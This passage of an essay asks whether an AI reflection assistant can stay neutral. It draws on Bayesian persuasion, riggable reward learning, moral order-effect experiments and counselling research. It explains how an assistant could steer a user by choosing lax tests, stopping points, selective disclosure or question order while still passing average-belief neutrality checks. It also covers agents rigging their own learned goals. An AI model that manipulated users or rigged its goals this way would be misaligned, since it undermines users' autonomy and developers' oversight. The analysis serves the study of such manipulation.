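5. If it doesn't, which has a chance of 0.4, her credence falls to 0, because the test never misses real suffering.
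6. Her average credence afterwards is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before.

Ana's average credence after any test must be 0.3, the same as before it. If she expected a test to make her more confident on average, she would have reason to be more confident now. This is also why no honest test can make her stop with probability above 0.6. She stops only when her credence is at least 0.5, so if she stops with probability *s*, her average credence is at least 0.5*s*. That average has to be 0.3, so *s* can't exceed 0.6.

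| Test | Ana's credence afterwards | Average credence | Chance she stops | Chance she decides correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Perfect | 1 or 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Lax | 0.5 or 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

A meat company would choose no test, so honest advisers with different aims can set the chance that Ana stops anywhere from 0 to 0.6. The last column shows that she is equally likely to decide correctly with the lax test or with no test, but the lax test makes her much more likely to do what the charity wants.

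The trick works because Ana's decision has a threshold. If she instead cut her meat consumption by a percentage equal to her credence, she would cut it by 30 percent on average after any honest test, so the charity would gain nothing by choosing a lax one.

It also requires the charity to choose the test in advance and report unwelcome results. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes this requirement. In the paper, a central bank sometimes publishes its official report and sometimes whatever message the country's leader prefers, and a firm deciding how much to invest can't tell which it is reading. Suppose Ana's assistant reports the result of a real test half the time and otherwise just claims to have found signs of suffering. Even if the real test is perfect, her credence after hearing of such signs is only 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46, so she never stops. The charity can therefore steer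 her further by being reliably honest.

### Stopping at the right moment

The charity doesn't even need a lax test. Suppose independent studies of the chickens each have a 70 percent chance of being right. The assistant shows them to Ana one at a time, in random order, and hides none. It stops as soon as the studies that found suffering outnumber the others by one.

Each study that found suffering multiplies Ana's odds by 0.7 / 0.3, or 7/3, and each of the others divides them by the same amount. She starts with odds of 3 to 7, so she reaches even odds, a credence of 0.5, once the studies that found suffering outnumber the others by one. This is certain to happen eventually if the chickens suffer, and has probability 3/7 if they don't. These are the same numbers as for the lax test, so she again stops eating meat with probability 0.6. The assistant doesn't need many studies, because the chance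 is already 42 percent after one and 51 percent within three.

If a Bayesian starts with credence *p*, the chance that an adviser ever raises it to *c* this way is at most *p*/*c*. To see why, suppose the assistant stops when Ana reaches *c*, which happens with probability *r*. Those cases contribute at least *r* × *c* to her average final credence, and the other cases contribute at least zero. The average must equal *p*, so *r* is at most *p*/*c*.

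With *p* = 0.3, the chance of getting Ana to a credence of 0.5 is at most 0.6, and the chance of getting her to 0.9 is at most a third. When she reaches 0.9, she should be wrong no more than one time in ten, so if the chickens don't suffer, an honest adviser has at most about a 5 percent chance of getting her there. Choosing when to stop can therefore often sway someone who is undecided, but it can rarely make a Bayesian confident of something false.

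### Why average belief is a poor test of neutrality

A developer might check an assistant's neutrality by measuring whether it changes users' credences on average. All three tests in the table would pass this check by Ana's own probabilities, including the one the charity picked for its effect. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the fixed average is the only constraint on a rational listener's beliefs, so any spread of credences that averages 0.3 could come from some honest test.

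An assistant can also fail this check without doing anything wrong. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, considers persuaders whose starting beliefs differ from their listener's. Suppose the assistant has read more than Ana and reasonably puts the chance that chickens suffer at 0.6. It should then expect a perfect test to raise her credence from 0.3 to 0.6 on average. If it already knows that they suffer, telling her so will raise her credence to 1, so an assistant required to keep her average at 0.3 would have to withhold that fact.

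### What listeners forget to count

Ana isn't a perfect Bayesian, though, and real people often fail to allow for what they haven't been shown. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed. It added numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three of these. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it before starting.

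In one task, participants estimated the average of six numbers. Those who had guessed high saw only four of them: 150, 110, 150 and 110. They could work out that the two missing numbers were below 100, and so 70 on average, which gives an estimate of 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. Their mean estimate was 119, compared with 110 in a control group that saw a 70 in place of each missing number.

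The figure of 119 combines very different responses. Only about half the participants followed a consistent strategy, and 87 percent of those either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. Almost 80 percent could say what a number above or below 100 would be on average, so the arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. A hint to pay attention to the numbers they couldn't see roughly halved the neglect. Harder sums increased it, even when the missing numbers were just as easy to work out. A moral conversation gives people much more to keep track of, so they may be even less likely to think about what the assistant left out.

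Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found similar neglect in an investment game in which people learned from others' results. In the experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders chose whether to disclose information to receivers. They disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Enke saw no improvement from feedback, so whether feedback helps may depend on the task or on how much people get. Ana would get none, because nobody can show her afterwards that her conclusion about meat was mistaken.

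The limits that protect a Bayesian don't hold for someone who forgets that evidence may have been left out. Suppose the assistant finds ten of the 70-percent studies, all of them real, and shows Ana only those that found suffering. If she forgets that there might be others, one study is enough to raise her probability of suffering to 0.5, and the chance that at least one of the ten found it is 98 percent. Four studies would raise her probability above 0.9, and the chance of at least four is 54 percent, compared with at most a third for a Bayesian.

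These figures assume that Ana ignores the missing studies completely, which many of Enke's participants didn't do. The assistant could also tell her, "I found ten studies, and these four found suffering." Enke's results with a hint suggest that this would help some people but not everyone.

### When there is no fact to find

So far, Ana has been uncertain about a fact. She might instead be sure that chickens suffer but unsure how much this should count against Sundays with her grandmother. If her values are under-defined, as Gloor thinks some people's are, no fact about her determines the weight *w* she puts on animals.

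The limits then no longer apply, because Ana can expect her values to change even though a Bayesian can't expect her credence to rise. She might predict that a month of cooking bean stew would make her care more about animals, and this wouldn't give her a reason to care more today. An assistant that suggested the month of bean stew could raise *w* for nearly everyone without violating any rule of probability.

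The model also leaves out much of what a reflection assistant does. A perfect Bayesian already knows everything that follows from her beliefs, so she would learn nothing from being asked whether a family custom would excuse cruelty to a dog, but Ana might change her mind. Even for factual questions, a post on the forum LessWrong that is also called *Bayesian persuasion* doubts that anyone could list the possible states of the world in most real cases.

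### Riggable and influenceable learning

Research on AI agents that learn their goals while acting provides a standard that covers values as well as facts. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a learning process as a rule that gives the probability of each possible goal, given everything that has happened. For Ana, we can replace the goals with the verdicts she might reach, and what has happened with the transcript of her conversation.

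A policy is a way of running the conversation. The overall chance of a given verdict under a policy is the chance of each possible transcript times the chance that the transcript leads to that verdict, summed over all transcripts. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point in the conversation onwards, this overall chance is the same for every policy, and *riggable* otherwise.

The process is *uninfluenceable* if the verdict depends only on facts the assistant can't change, so that the transcript is only evidence about those facts. Formally, P(verdict | transcript) = Σ P(verdict | world) × P(world | transcript), where the sum is over all the ways the world might be. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

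Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who chooses which parent to ask about a career, and who will become a banker or a doctor depending on what that parent says.

| What the child knows | Does the choice of parent change the chance of "banker"? | Could it change the answer? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | No | No | Uninfluenceable |
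| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | No | Yes, if they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes | Riggable |

In the riggable case, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. If banking earns 10 points and medicine 1, a child who wants points will ask the mother, even if asking her means losing a point under either career. An assistant that developers reward for satisfying whatever values Ana ends up with would have a similar incentive to give her values that are easy to satisfy.

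This standard compares policies with one another, so the 0.4 gap between Ana's original conversations is enough to fail it, whatever the baseline. Taken literally, though, "every policy" includes absurd conversations and silence, and hardly any assistant would pass if those counted. A developer would therefore have to say which conversations she was comparing, and could then report the largest gap between them.

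She would also have to say what she was measuring. The charity's lax test leaves Ana's credence uninfluenceable, since whether chickens suffer doesn't depend on the assistant. The charity's assistant would therefore pass a certification that covered only Ana's beliefs, even though the choice of test can raise the chance that she stops from 0 to 0.6. It would fail a certification that covered her decisions, but so would an assistant that used a perfect test, because Ana is more likely to stop after a perfect test than after silence.

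Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, so that the agent can't change what it will learn. An agent that has to follow whatever is written in an envelope an hour from now can write its own instructions. If it instead has to follow what someone would have written had it never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. Similarly, a developer could define Ana's real verdict as the one she would have reached after an evening of thinking alone. But somebody still has to choose that baseline, and the method works equally well with any other. In their simulation, they made the mother's answer the correct one by making a visit to her the default.

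Letting users control the conversation also makes it harder to certify. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Ana can change the subject, reject a question or decide halfway through that consistency matters less than she thought. Most people would still want an assistant to allow this.

Even an unriggable process can change what everybody concludes. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for winning a chess game, where a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it is rewarded for losing instead. With or without the swap, the chance that it ends up wanting white to win is a half, so the process is unriggable, but the swap reverses its goal in every game.

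The same could happen with people. Suppose that, of 100 users whom the assistant can't tell apart, 50 would give up meat only after Ana's first conversation and the other 50 only after her second. If the developer compared the two conversations in a randomised trial, about half the users in each group would give up meat. The developer would see no difference in their effects, even though every user's answer depended on which conversation they had.

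## Whether the order of questions changes moral conclusions

The 100 users whose answers depended on which conversation they had are imaginary. Ana's two conversations can't show whether real people are like those users, because the conversations differ in facts and wording as well as order. Psychologists have isolated the effect of order by asking people about the same moral cases in different sequences.

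Most of these experiments use two cases about a runaway train that will kill several people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man into its path. People tend to accept diverting the train but not pushing the man.

In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) presented three sets of dilemmas in one order or its reverse. They found that order mattered in the set of variations on the train case, but had no major effect in the other two sets, which had more varied dilemmas.

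Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel reanalysed those results in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (2012) and noticed that order affected some judgments more than others. In one of the varied sets, people rated diverting the train at 2.9 on a scale from −5 to 5 when that case came first, but at only 1.5 when it followed two cases in which killing a healthy person would save five dying ones. Their ratings of those two cases hardly changed. Lanteri and colleagues had found something similar in 2008. In their experiment, 94 percent of people accepted diverting the train when Switch came first and 78 percent when it came after Push, but just under half accepted pushing the man in either order.

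A pattern found by searching old data may be due to chance, so Wiegmann and colleagues ran their own experiment with 50 participants. Half went from Push through three in-between cases to Switch, and the other half went the opposite way. Participants rated from 1 to 6 whether the person in the story should act. A separate group of 100 people had rated one case each.

| Case | Rated alone | Sequence starting with Switch | Sequence starting with Push |
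|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| In-between case nearest Push | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Middle case | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| In-between case nearest Switch | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

About 70 percent of participants approved of diverting the train when they saw that case first, and about 70 percent disapproved when they saw it last. Wiegmann and colleagues suspect that the effect was so large because each case differed only slightly from the one before, so people never reached an obvious place to change their answer. But they didn't compare small steps with large ones, and 25 people per group is too few to measure the effect precisely. If their explanation is right, an assistant that asked Ana about a dog, then a pig, then a hen and finally the stew might influence her more than one that went straight from the dog to the stew.

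### Philosophers and reflection

Training in ethics doesn't seem to protect people from order effects. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. They also asked participants about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a side effect of bringing it about. The doctrine would explain why pushing the man is worse than diverting the train.

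*The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, a blog post about the results (Schwitzgebel, 2012), reports that 62 percent of philosophers who saw Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who saw Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases influenced answers in the same direction as the first, the gap grew to 70 percent versus 28 percent. Among people with a PhD who worked on ethics, the figures were 62 percent and 29 percent.

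Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) tested whether anything reduced these effects. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), they rated diverting the train at 3.2 when that case came first and 4.2 when it came second. Philosophers' ratings shifted about as much as everyone else's, even among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the problem and those who claimed to be experts on it.

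Half the participants were also told to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the other participants, but the order effect didn't detectably shrink.

The instructions did lower the share of participants who rated the two cases as equally bad, from 54 percent without them to 39 percent with them. An assistant that told Ana to take her time might therefore change her conclusion without making it depend any less on which question came first.

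### Learning from the first case

Someone who rates Switch after Push might have learned something from Push, such as that saving more lives doesn't always justify killing. So if they rate Switch differently from someone who rates it first, the difference needn't be a bias. Likewise, if thinking about dogs made Ana stricter about the stew, she might say that this was why she wanted help thinking.

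The question about double effect is a better test because everyone had seen all the cases before answering it, so a difference between the groups can't come from one group having seen a case that the other hadn't. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman failed to replicate the order effect on this question in 2015. Among philosophers, 59 percent accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62 percent after seeing it second. Among the other participants, the figures were 51 and 58 percent, a difference in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

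Unlike in the earlier study, participants in the later one answered questions about disasters between the train cases and the question about the doctrine, and half received instructions to reflect. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones, which is too few for a fair comparison.

So there is good evidence that question order changes the judgments people make along the way, but much weaker evidence that it changes what they believe after considering everything. The second effect matters more for Ana if the assistant covers both animals and family before she decides. But if the assistant stops as soon as she reaches an answer, a judgment she made along the way becomes her conclusion, as happened in both of her original conversations.

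Leaving a case out may matter more than moving it. For some participants, the 2015 study replaced Push with a version in which the man falls through a trapdoor. Of the philosophers who saw the trapdoor version, 32 percent later said that harming someone face to face was morally better than harming them less personally, compared with 22 percent of those who saw Push. The order of the cases had no detectable effect on their answers to that question.

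### Why the effect usually runs one way

Seeing Push first affects judgments of Switch more than seeing Switch first affects judgments of Push. The 2015 participants did rate pushing the man slightly less harshly when it came second (5.2 instead of 5.5), but that change is less than a third as large as the change for Switch.

Schwitzgebel thinks part of the cause is a wish to be consistent. People who have just condemned pushing the man feel they should condemn something similar. But consistency alone would work in both directions, and people who had accepted diverting the train would feel some pressure to accept pushing the man, so something else must make the condemnation harder to give up.

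Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that the need for a justification might explain why the order of questions changes the judgment about Switch but not the one about pushing the man. People usually give reasons for forbidding an action, but not for permitting an ordinary one such as breathing. Someone who condemns pushing the man may think of a rule such as "You must not kill an innocent person" and then apply it to diverting the train as well. Another possible explanation is emotion. The thought of pushing a man to his death may be upsetting enough to keep that judgment fixed, while Switch provokes no comparable emotion. Wiegmann and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

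The first case might also change what people notice in the second. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Sam Rickless suggested that the diversion stands out to people who see Switch first, while people who have just seen Push pay more attention to the person's action. Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) explain one-way effects with a similar theory, in which people map part of the first case's causal structure onto the second. Push makes the path from the act to the victim's death prominent, and people can then find the same path in Switch.

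All of these explanations suggest that starting with a clear wrong makes people stricter about less clear cases. If this also holds for questions about meat, an assistant that asked about cruelty to a dog first would tend to make users stricter about the stew, while asking about the stew first would barely change their views on dogs. Starting with the clearest case is sensible teaching practice, so a developer could easily introduce this effect without having any view about meat.

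### How many people change their answers

Question order hardly changes many moral judgments. In the Göttingen experiment, the ratings of Push were identical in both orders, and Petrinovich and O'Neill concluded that such effects are sometimes small and sometimes absent. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, replies that stable verdicts aren't enough, because framing can still change how strongly people hold them. Ana might conclude after either conversation that she should give up meat, but be sure enough to act on it after only one.

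It is also hard to tell how many people an order effect influences. In the experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, the two groups differed by 16 percentage points. If answering Push first never made anyone more willing to divert the train, order decided the answer for 16 percent of people. But the 6 percent who rejected diverting the train when that question came first might have accepted it after Push. In that case, another 22 percent must be people who would accept it when it came first but reject it after Push, so order decided the answer for 28 percent.

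In the 2015 study, 24 percent of people rated Push and Switch as equally bad when Switch came first, compared with 45 percent when Push came first. Based on these figures, order could have decided whether people gave the two the same rating for anywhere from 21 to 69 percent of them.

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, criticise an earlier review for subtracting one group's percentage from the other's to conclude that about 80 percent of people's moral intuitions don't change with framing. Their own meta-analysis covers wording, such as "lives saved" or "lives lost", not order. Across 146 experiments, they found an average effect of *d* = 0.50 when different people saw each wording, or 0.22 after correcting for publication bias.

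Asking the same people twice is a better way to count how many change their answers. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four kinds of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case against relying on some moral judgments. But people also change their answers when the order stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people the same six dilemmas in the same order twice, about a week apart. Ten percent moved from one side of the scale to the other on a footbridge case, and 20 percent did so on another dilemma.

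Suppose a developer repeated Ana's conversation with users a week later in the opposite order and found that 30 percent had changed their minds. If 20 percent would have done so even if the order had stayed the same, the new order accounts for about 10 points of the change. The other 20 points would matter less for neutrality, unless those changes mostly favored one side.

### Going back over earlier answers

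Moral philosophers have a method, called *reflective equilibrium*, that might seem to solve the problem. Someone compares her judgments about particular cases with her general principles and revises either until they fit. She can return to any belief, so it shouldn't matter which one came up first. According to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, Horne and colleagues found in 2015 that people do sometimes change their minds when they realise that a moral judgment conflicts with a principle they hold.

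Jeremy Pierce, a commenter on Schwitzgebel's post, made a related objection to Schwitzgebel's reading of the double effect result. He argued that choosing a principle to fit one's judgments about cases is a respectable way to do ethics, even though it also looks like rationalisation. Schwitzgebel answered that the problem is where the judgments come from. If they depend on the order of the questions, which philosophers wouldn't accept as a reason, then so does a principle chosen to fit them.

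Whether going back and forth between principles and judgments removes the influence of order depends on how people do it. In 2021, Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun published a formal model that separates reflective equilibrium from the process of reaching it. A process can end in different places, even if a person's beliefs fit together well in each. One reason, Gloor suggests in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, is that a person might become more attached to her principles each time her beliefs fit together.

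A toy version shows how this would work with Ana's four beliefs, which she can't consistently hold together. Suppose each belief starts with a strength of 5, and she considers them one at a time. Whenever the beliefs she has considered so far are consistent, each of them gains a point. When the fourth creates a contradiction, she drops the weakest.

| Belief | Strength when the stew comes last | Strength when the stew comes first |
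|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to make an animal suffer for a minor benefit | 8 | 7 |
| Buying meat for the stew makes an animal suffer | 7 | 6 |
| The benefit of using meat in the stew is minor | 6 | 5 (dropped) |
| It is not wrong to buy meat for the stew | 5 (dropped) | 8 |

In one order she gives up meat in the stew, and in the other she decides that the benefit isn't minor after all. If her belief that the stew is fine had started at a strength of 7, she would have kept it in both orders. In this model, order changes the outcome only when the competing beliefs start out about equally strong. This roughly fits the experiments, in which people's firm condemnation of pushing the man barely changed.

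Order can matter even if beliefs never get stronger. Suppose Ana has three beliefs:

- She should eat what her grandmother cooks (strength 5).
- She should never eat meat (strength 6).
- Eating animals that lived well is fine (strength 7).

The second belief conflicts with each of the others, but the first and third are compatible if her grandmother buys from a good farm. When two beliefs conflict, she drops the weaker one. If she considers them in the order listed, the second defeats the first and the third then defeats the second, so she is left with only the third. If she considers the second, then the third, then the first, she keeps the first and third. In the listed order, she gives up a belief about her grandmother because of a principle she later rejects.

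An assistant could fix this by reminding Ana of a dropped belief when her reason for dropping it no longer holds. So reaching different conclusions when the questions come in a different order doesn't always mean that a person's values are under-defined, since Ana only forgot to reconsider a belief. In the previous example, reconsidering wouldn't help, because the belief she dropped would still be the weakest.

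### Choosing an order for Ana

The train experiments used questionnaires, so extending their results to conversations with an AI is an inference. A developer could test this inference by giving users the same questions in different orders, recording their views after each question, and asking for a conclusion only after the last one. If users given different orders disagreed halfway through but agreed at the end, the developer could remove most of the effect by keeping the assistant from stopping early. If they still disagreed at the end, the developer would need another remedy.

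*Counterbalancing* means giving each order to an equal share of users. Experimenters do this to stop order from distorting an average. Half the users would start with animals and half with family. Five questions have 120 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, but a developer needs only five orders to put each of five questions in each position once.

Counterbalancing removes the advantage that one side gets from always going first. It doesn't help Ana, who still gets only one order, and when the order effect runs mostly one way, averaging across orders doesn't cancel it. In the Göttingen experiment, the average rating of Switch across both orders was 3.38, slightly on the disapproving side of the scale's midpoint of 3.5. People who saw only Switch gave it 4.45. Counterbalancing would therefore produce a group that leaned slightly against an action that most people accept when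 they consider it alone. The judgment people make when they see only Switch isn't necessarily correct, but the example shows that a group's average can be balanced across orders and still be affected by order.

Averages can also hide how much order matters. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five language models to choose the worse of two moral violations, then repeated each question with the options reversed. They did this at six levels of severity, which gave 30 sets of choices. In 26 of them, reversing the options changed how the model ranked moral principles or whether it had a consistent ranking. But when they averaged the answers over both orders and all severity levels, four of the five models appeared to have consistent rankings, which were very similar to each other. The models answered without reasoning first, and might do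 better if allowed to reason. Still, a developer who looked only at averages could miss that an assistant's moral judgments depend on the order of the options.

The second remedy is to run the conversation in several orders and report any differences in the conclusions. Gloor's imaginary adviser can try different orders on copies of Ana. A developer today could ask a language model to play Ana, but Wasson and colleagues' results suggest that the model might respond to order differently than she would. Telling her what happened with real users would be more reliable, for example that people who started with animals gave up meat more often than people who started with their families. She would then know that her answer might depend on where she began.

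It is unclear whether this would make Ana's answer depend less on the order. When a commenter proposed telling philosophers about order effects and letting them reconsider, Schwitzgebel replied that the information might well weaken the effect, but might also increase it by strengthening their wish to be consistent. The assistant could instead go through the questions with Ana again a week later in the opposite order. If she reached a different conclusion, it could tell her so without trying to resolve the difference. But she might have changed her mind regardless of the order, and if she gave the same answer, she might just have remembered it.

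The third remedy is to let Ana choose where to start. The developer then no longer controls the order, which would satisfy critics who object mainly to one person directing another's choice. But the order can still affect her in ways she doesn't know about. She would probably start with whatever was already on her mind. In the toy model, the belief she considers first gains the most strength, so letting users choose would tend to entrench the views they arrived with. The assistant could warn her about this, but if she knew exactly where each order led, she could choose her conclusion by choosing her first question.

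## What nondirective counselling achieved

Letting Ana choose where to start is an old idea in psychotherapy. In the 1940s the psychologist Carl Rogers built a method around letting the client lead, and genetic counsellors later adopted a similar norm. *Nondirectiveness* is the rule that a counsellor should not lead the client towards a particular decision. Researchers have recorded sessions with both kinds of counsellor, so there is some evidence on whether people who sincerely try not to steer others succeed.

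### Choosing what to reflect

In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, Rogers (1946) asked counsellors to avoid advice, persuasion, interpretation and even questions. These limits are stricter than those on Lara's Socratic assistant, which does little except ask questions. Rogers's counsellor mostly listens and "reflects", putting the client's apparent feelings into words so that the client can confirm or correct them.

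A counsellor who only reflects still has to choose what to reflect. A psychology textbook from Macmillan reprints part of a session with Carl Rogers in which a young man weeps because someone who mattered to him called him no good, then says defiantly that he doesn't care. Rogers answers that some part of him must care, because some part of him is weeping. Rogers may well have been right, but he chose to respond to the tears when he could have repeated the young man's words.

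According to Bozarth's history of the approach, Rogers and his colleagues were the first to study therapy from audio recordings, and in 1945 Snyder coded 48 interviews and found the therapists consistently nondirective. But a therapist can avoid giving advice and still respond more warmly to some remarks than to others. In 1966 Charles Truax looked for this in recordings of a single long therapy that Rogers had conducted, and found that Rogers responded selectively to some kinds of talk, which then became more frequent.

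Laboratory experiments from the same period supported the same conclusion. Eelen, Depreeuw and Van Den Bergh (2018), in *The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus*, describe the "hm-hm" experiments, in which an experimenter changed what people talked about by murmuring approval at the right moments. Critics quickly used these results against Rogers. Eelen and his co-authors were behaviour therapists, rivals of Rogers's school, but they admit that the experiments now look somewhat naive because the experimenters decided in advance what would count as encouragement, without considering who was giving it to whom.

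Truax's evidence is also weak. He studied one client, and someone who is recovering may talk differently whoever is listening. Clients also influence therapists, so a recording alone can't show who was influencing whom. A better test is to turn the encouragement on and off. *Chasing change talk* (Glynn and Moyers, 2010) reports an experiment in which counsellors talking to clients about their drinking switched styles every 12 minutes. "Change talk", meaning anything the client says in favour of changing, rose when counsellors tried to draw it out and fell again when they switched to a more neutral discussion.

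This supports Truax's suspicion that encouragement works, but it also partly supports Rogers, because the counsellors could reduce their influence when they tried. The experiment doesn't show that the neutral stretches had no influence.

### Offering a test

Genetic counsellors explain the risks of inherited disease to people who may be deciding whether to have a child or continue a pregnancy. *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* traces their norm of nondirectiveness to the United States at the end of the 1960s, and says it became established internationally in the 1980s. Counsellors wanted to get away from paternalistic medicine, and especially from eugenics. Because they advised people about inherited disease, they had an obvious reason to insist that they weren't telling people whether to have children.

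The norm became very popular. *Attitudes of genetic counselors* (Wertz and Fletcher, 1988) reports a survey of medical geneticists in 18 countries. Of the 677 who replied, between 92 and 94 percent called nondirective approaches appropriate. About a third of those contacted didn't reply.

Counsellors found it harder to follow the norm than to approve of it. In the 1990s Susan Michie and colleagues counted advice, evaluation and reinforcement in recorded consultations, and also collected counsellors' and clients' own descriptions. The counselling was not uniformly nondirective by any of these measures. Counsellors were more likely to advise clients of lower socioeconomic status and clients who seemed very concerned. Counsellors with training in counselling were also more likely to make evaluative remarks. They may have seen harder cases, so this doesn't show that training made them more evaluative,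 but it gives no evidence that training removes steering.

Counts like these can exaggerate the problem. Telling a client to bring her sister's medical records is advice, but it hardly pushes her towards ending a pregnancy. The difference between richer and poorer clients is more troubling, because it suggests that counsellors decided who needed guidance partly by social class.

Some of the pressure to be directive comes from clients. *Professionals' views on providing personalized recurrence risks for de novo mutations* cites midwives and obstetricians who said they slipped into being directive, partly because patients asked for it. *Applying and assessing the PEERS model on genetic counseling training in China* describes a training exercise in which participants saw guidance as crucial when playing patients but were reluctant to give any when playing professionals. Some also said that in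 real clinics they openly recommend a decision, because families of children with disabilities get too little support. One gave the example of discouraging parents from raising a child with Down syndrome, which is close to what the norm of nondirectiveness was meant to prevent.

Even a counsellor who never says anything directive has to decide what to offer. Clarke (1991), in *Is non-directive genetic counselling possible?*, argued that offering a prenatal test implies a recommendation to take it, and so a tacit recommendation to end the pregnancy if the test finds an abnormality. The likely reasoning is that a couple will assume a health service wouldn't offer a test unless it thought the test worth having. If doctors can't treat the condition, the main thing the result makes possible is an abortion. The counsellor may be even-handed from then on, but the couple will already have taken the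 offer as a suggestion.

Clarke argued that a clinic with acceptable aims can still convey a recommendation through what it offers. He wasn't accusing geneticists of wanting this. West (1993) reports in *Born Imperfect* that Clarke thought geneticists' aims should include the welfare of people with genetic disorders, but not the prevention of genetic disease through abortion.

Some offers, however, barely imply a recommendation. A waiter who offers dessert isn't telling anyone to eat it, and a counsellor can weaken the implication by saying that many couples decline the test. The implied recommendation is probably strongest when a clinic routinely offers a test to everybody. Keeping quiet about the test isn't neutral, because some couples who would want it may not know it exists.

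An assistant faces Clarke's problem whenever it raises something the user didn't ask about. If Ana asks for a stew recipe and the assistant brings up animal welfare, she can reasonably infer that it sees something wrong with the stew. Clarke's argument is weaker when she asks whether she should give up meat, because she raised the question herself, but it still applies to each fact the assistant chooses to mention.

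### Arguments that the client supplies

Motivational interviewing keeps much of Rogers's style but drops his neutrality. William Miller developed it in the early 1980s to help people with drinking problems. The counsellor listens with empathy and doesn't argue, but she tries to get the client to state the reasons for drinking less. When the client defends drinking, she responds respectfully but doesn't encourage the client to elaborate.

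Miller and Rose's *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* describes an experiment in which the same counsellors used either motivational interviewing or a more confrontational style. Clients in the motivational interviews voiced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance. An assistant could treat Ana the same way by asking what bothers her about the sheds, saying "tell me more" whenever she mentioned animals, and only politely acknowledging her remarks about her grandmother. Ana would supply every argument herself, and the assistant would never have to state an opinion or break Lara's rules against fallacies and contradictions.

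Miller and Rose also describe a New Zealand trial that compared this kind of motivational counselling with nondirective counselling for people with moderately severe drinking problems. Six months later, the motivational group was doing significantly less heavy drinking, while the nondirective group did no better than people who had only the usual treatment. So counsellors who tried not to steer clients did affect them differently from counsellors who tried to. That lack of effect is disappointing for someone with a drinking problem, but it may be exactly what Ana wants from an assistant.

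It is less clear that the talk itself causes clients to change. Miller's team twice found that the amount of change talk in a session didn't predict what clients did afterwards. The linguist Paul Amrhein reanalysed one set of recordings and found that abstinence was associated with a steady increase in the *strength* of clients' commitment during the session. Other studies have found that the amount matters too. Miller and Rose suggest that what clients say may be only an outward sign of a decision they are making privately. If so, an assistant could get Ana to talk a lot about chickens without changing what she eats.

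Their review also gives a reason to doubt counsellors' reports of being nondirective, even sincere ones. After a workshop on motivational interviewing, clinicians believed they had become much more skilled, but recordings showed only modest changes in their behaviour and no difference in how their clients responded. Clinicians' ratings of their own skill were unrelated to trained coders' ratings. Not steering is a different skill, but it would be surprising if people judged their own ability at it much more accurately.

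### An even list with an uneven effect

A counsellor who wants to stay neutral might ask the client to list the pros and cons. Benjamin Franklin recommended this to Joseph Priestley in 1772. Franklin would divide a sheet of paper into two columns, add reasons over three or four days, strike out reasons that balanced each other, and see which side had something left. Therapists call their version *decisional balance* and give both columns equal attention.

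Giving equal attention to the pros and cons of a choice doesn't mean that both have the same effect. In a 2006 trial with 509 heavy-drinking students, Kate Carey and colleagues found that motivational interviewing reduced drinking compared with a control group, but not when they added a list of the pros and cons. They noted that filling in the list had reminded students what they liked about drinking.

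Four experiments that Nenkov and Gollwitzer published in 2012 suggest when this happens. Participants considered the good and bad consequences of pursuing a real goal of their own. Those who were still deciding whether to pursue the goal became less committed to it, while those who had already decided became more committed, apparently because thinking about the drawbacks led them to defend their decision.

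If moral decisions work this way, the same list could make Ana, who is undecided, less committed to giving up meat, and make a friend who had decided last week to become a vegetarian more committed.

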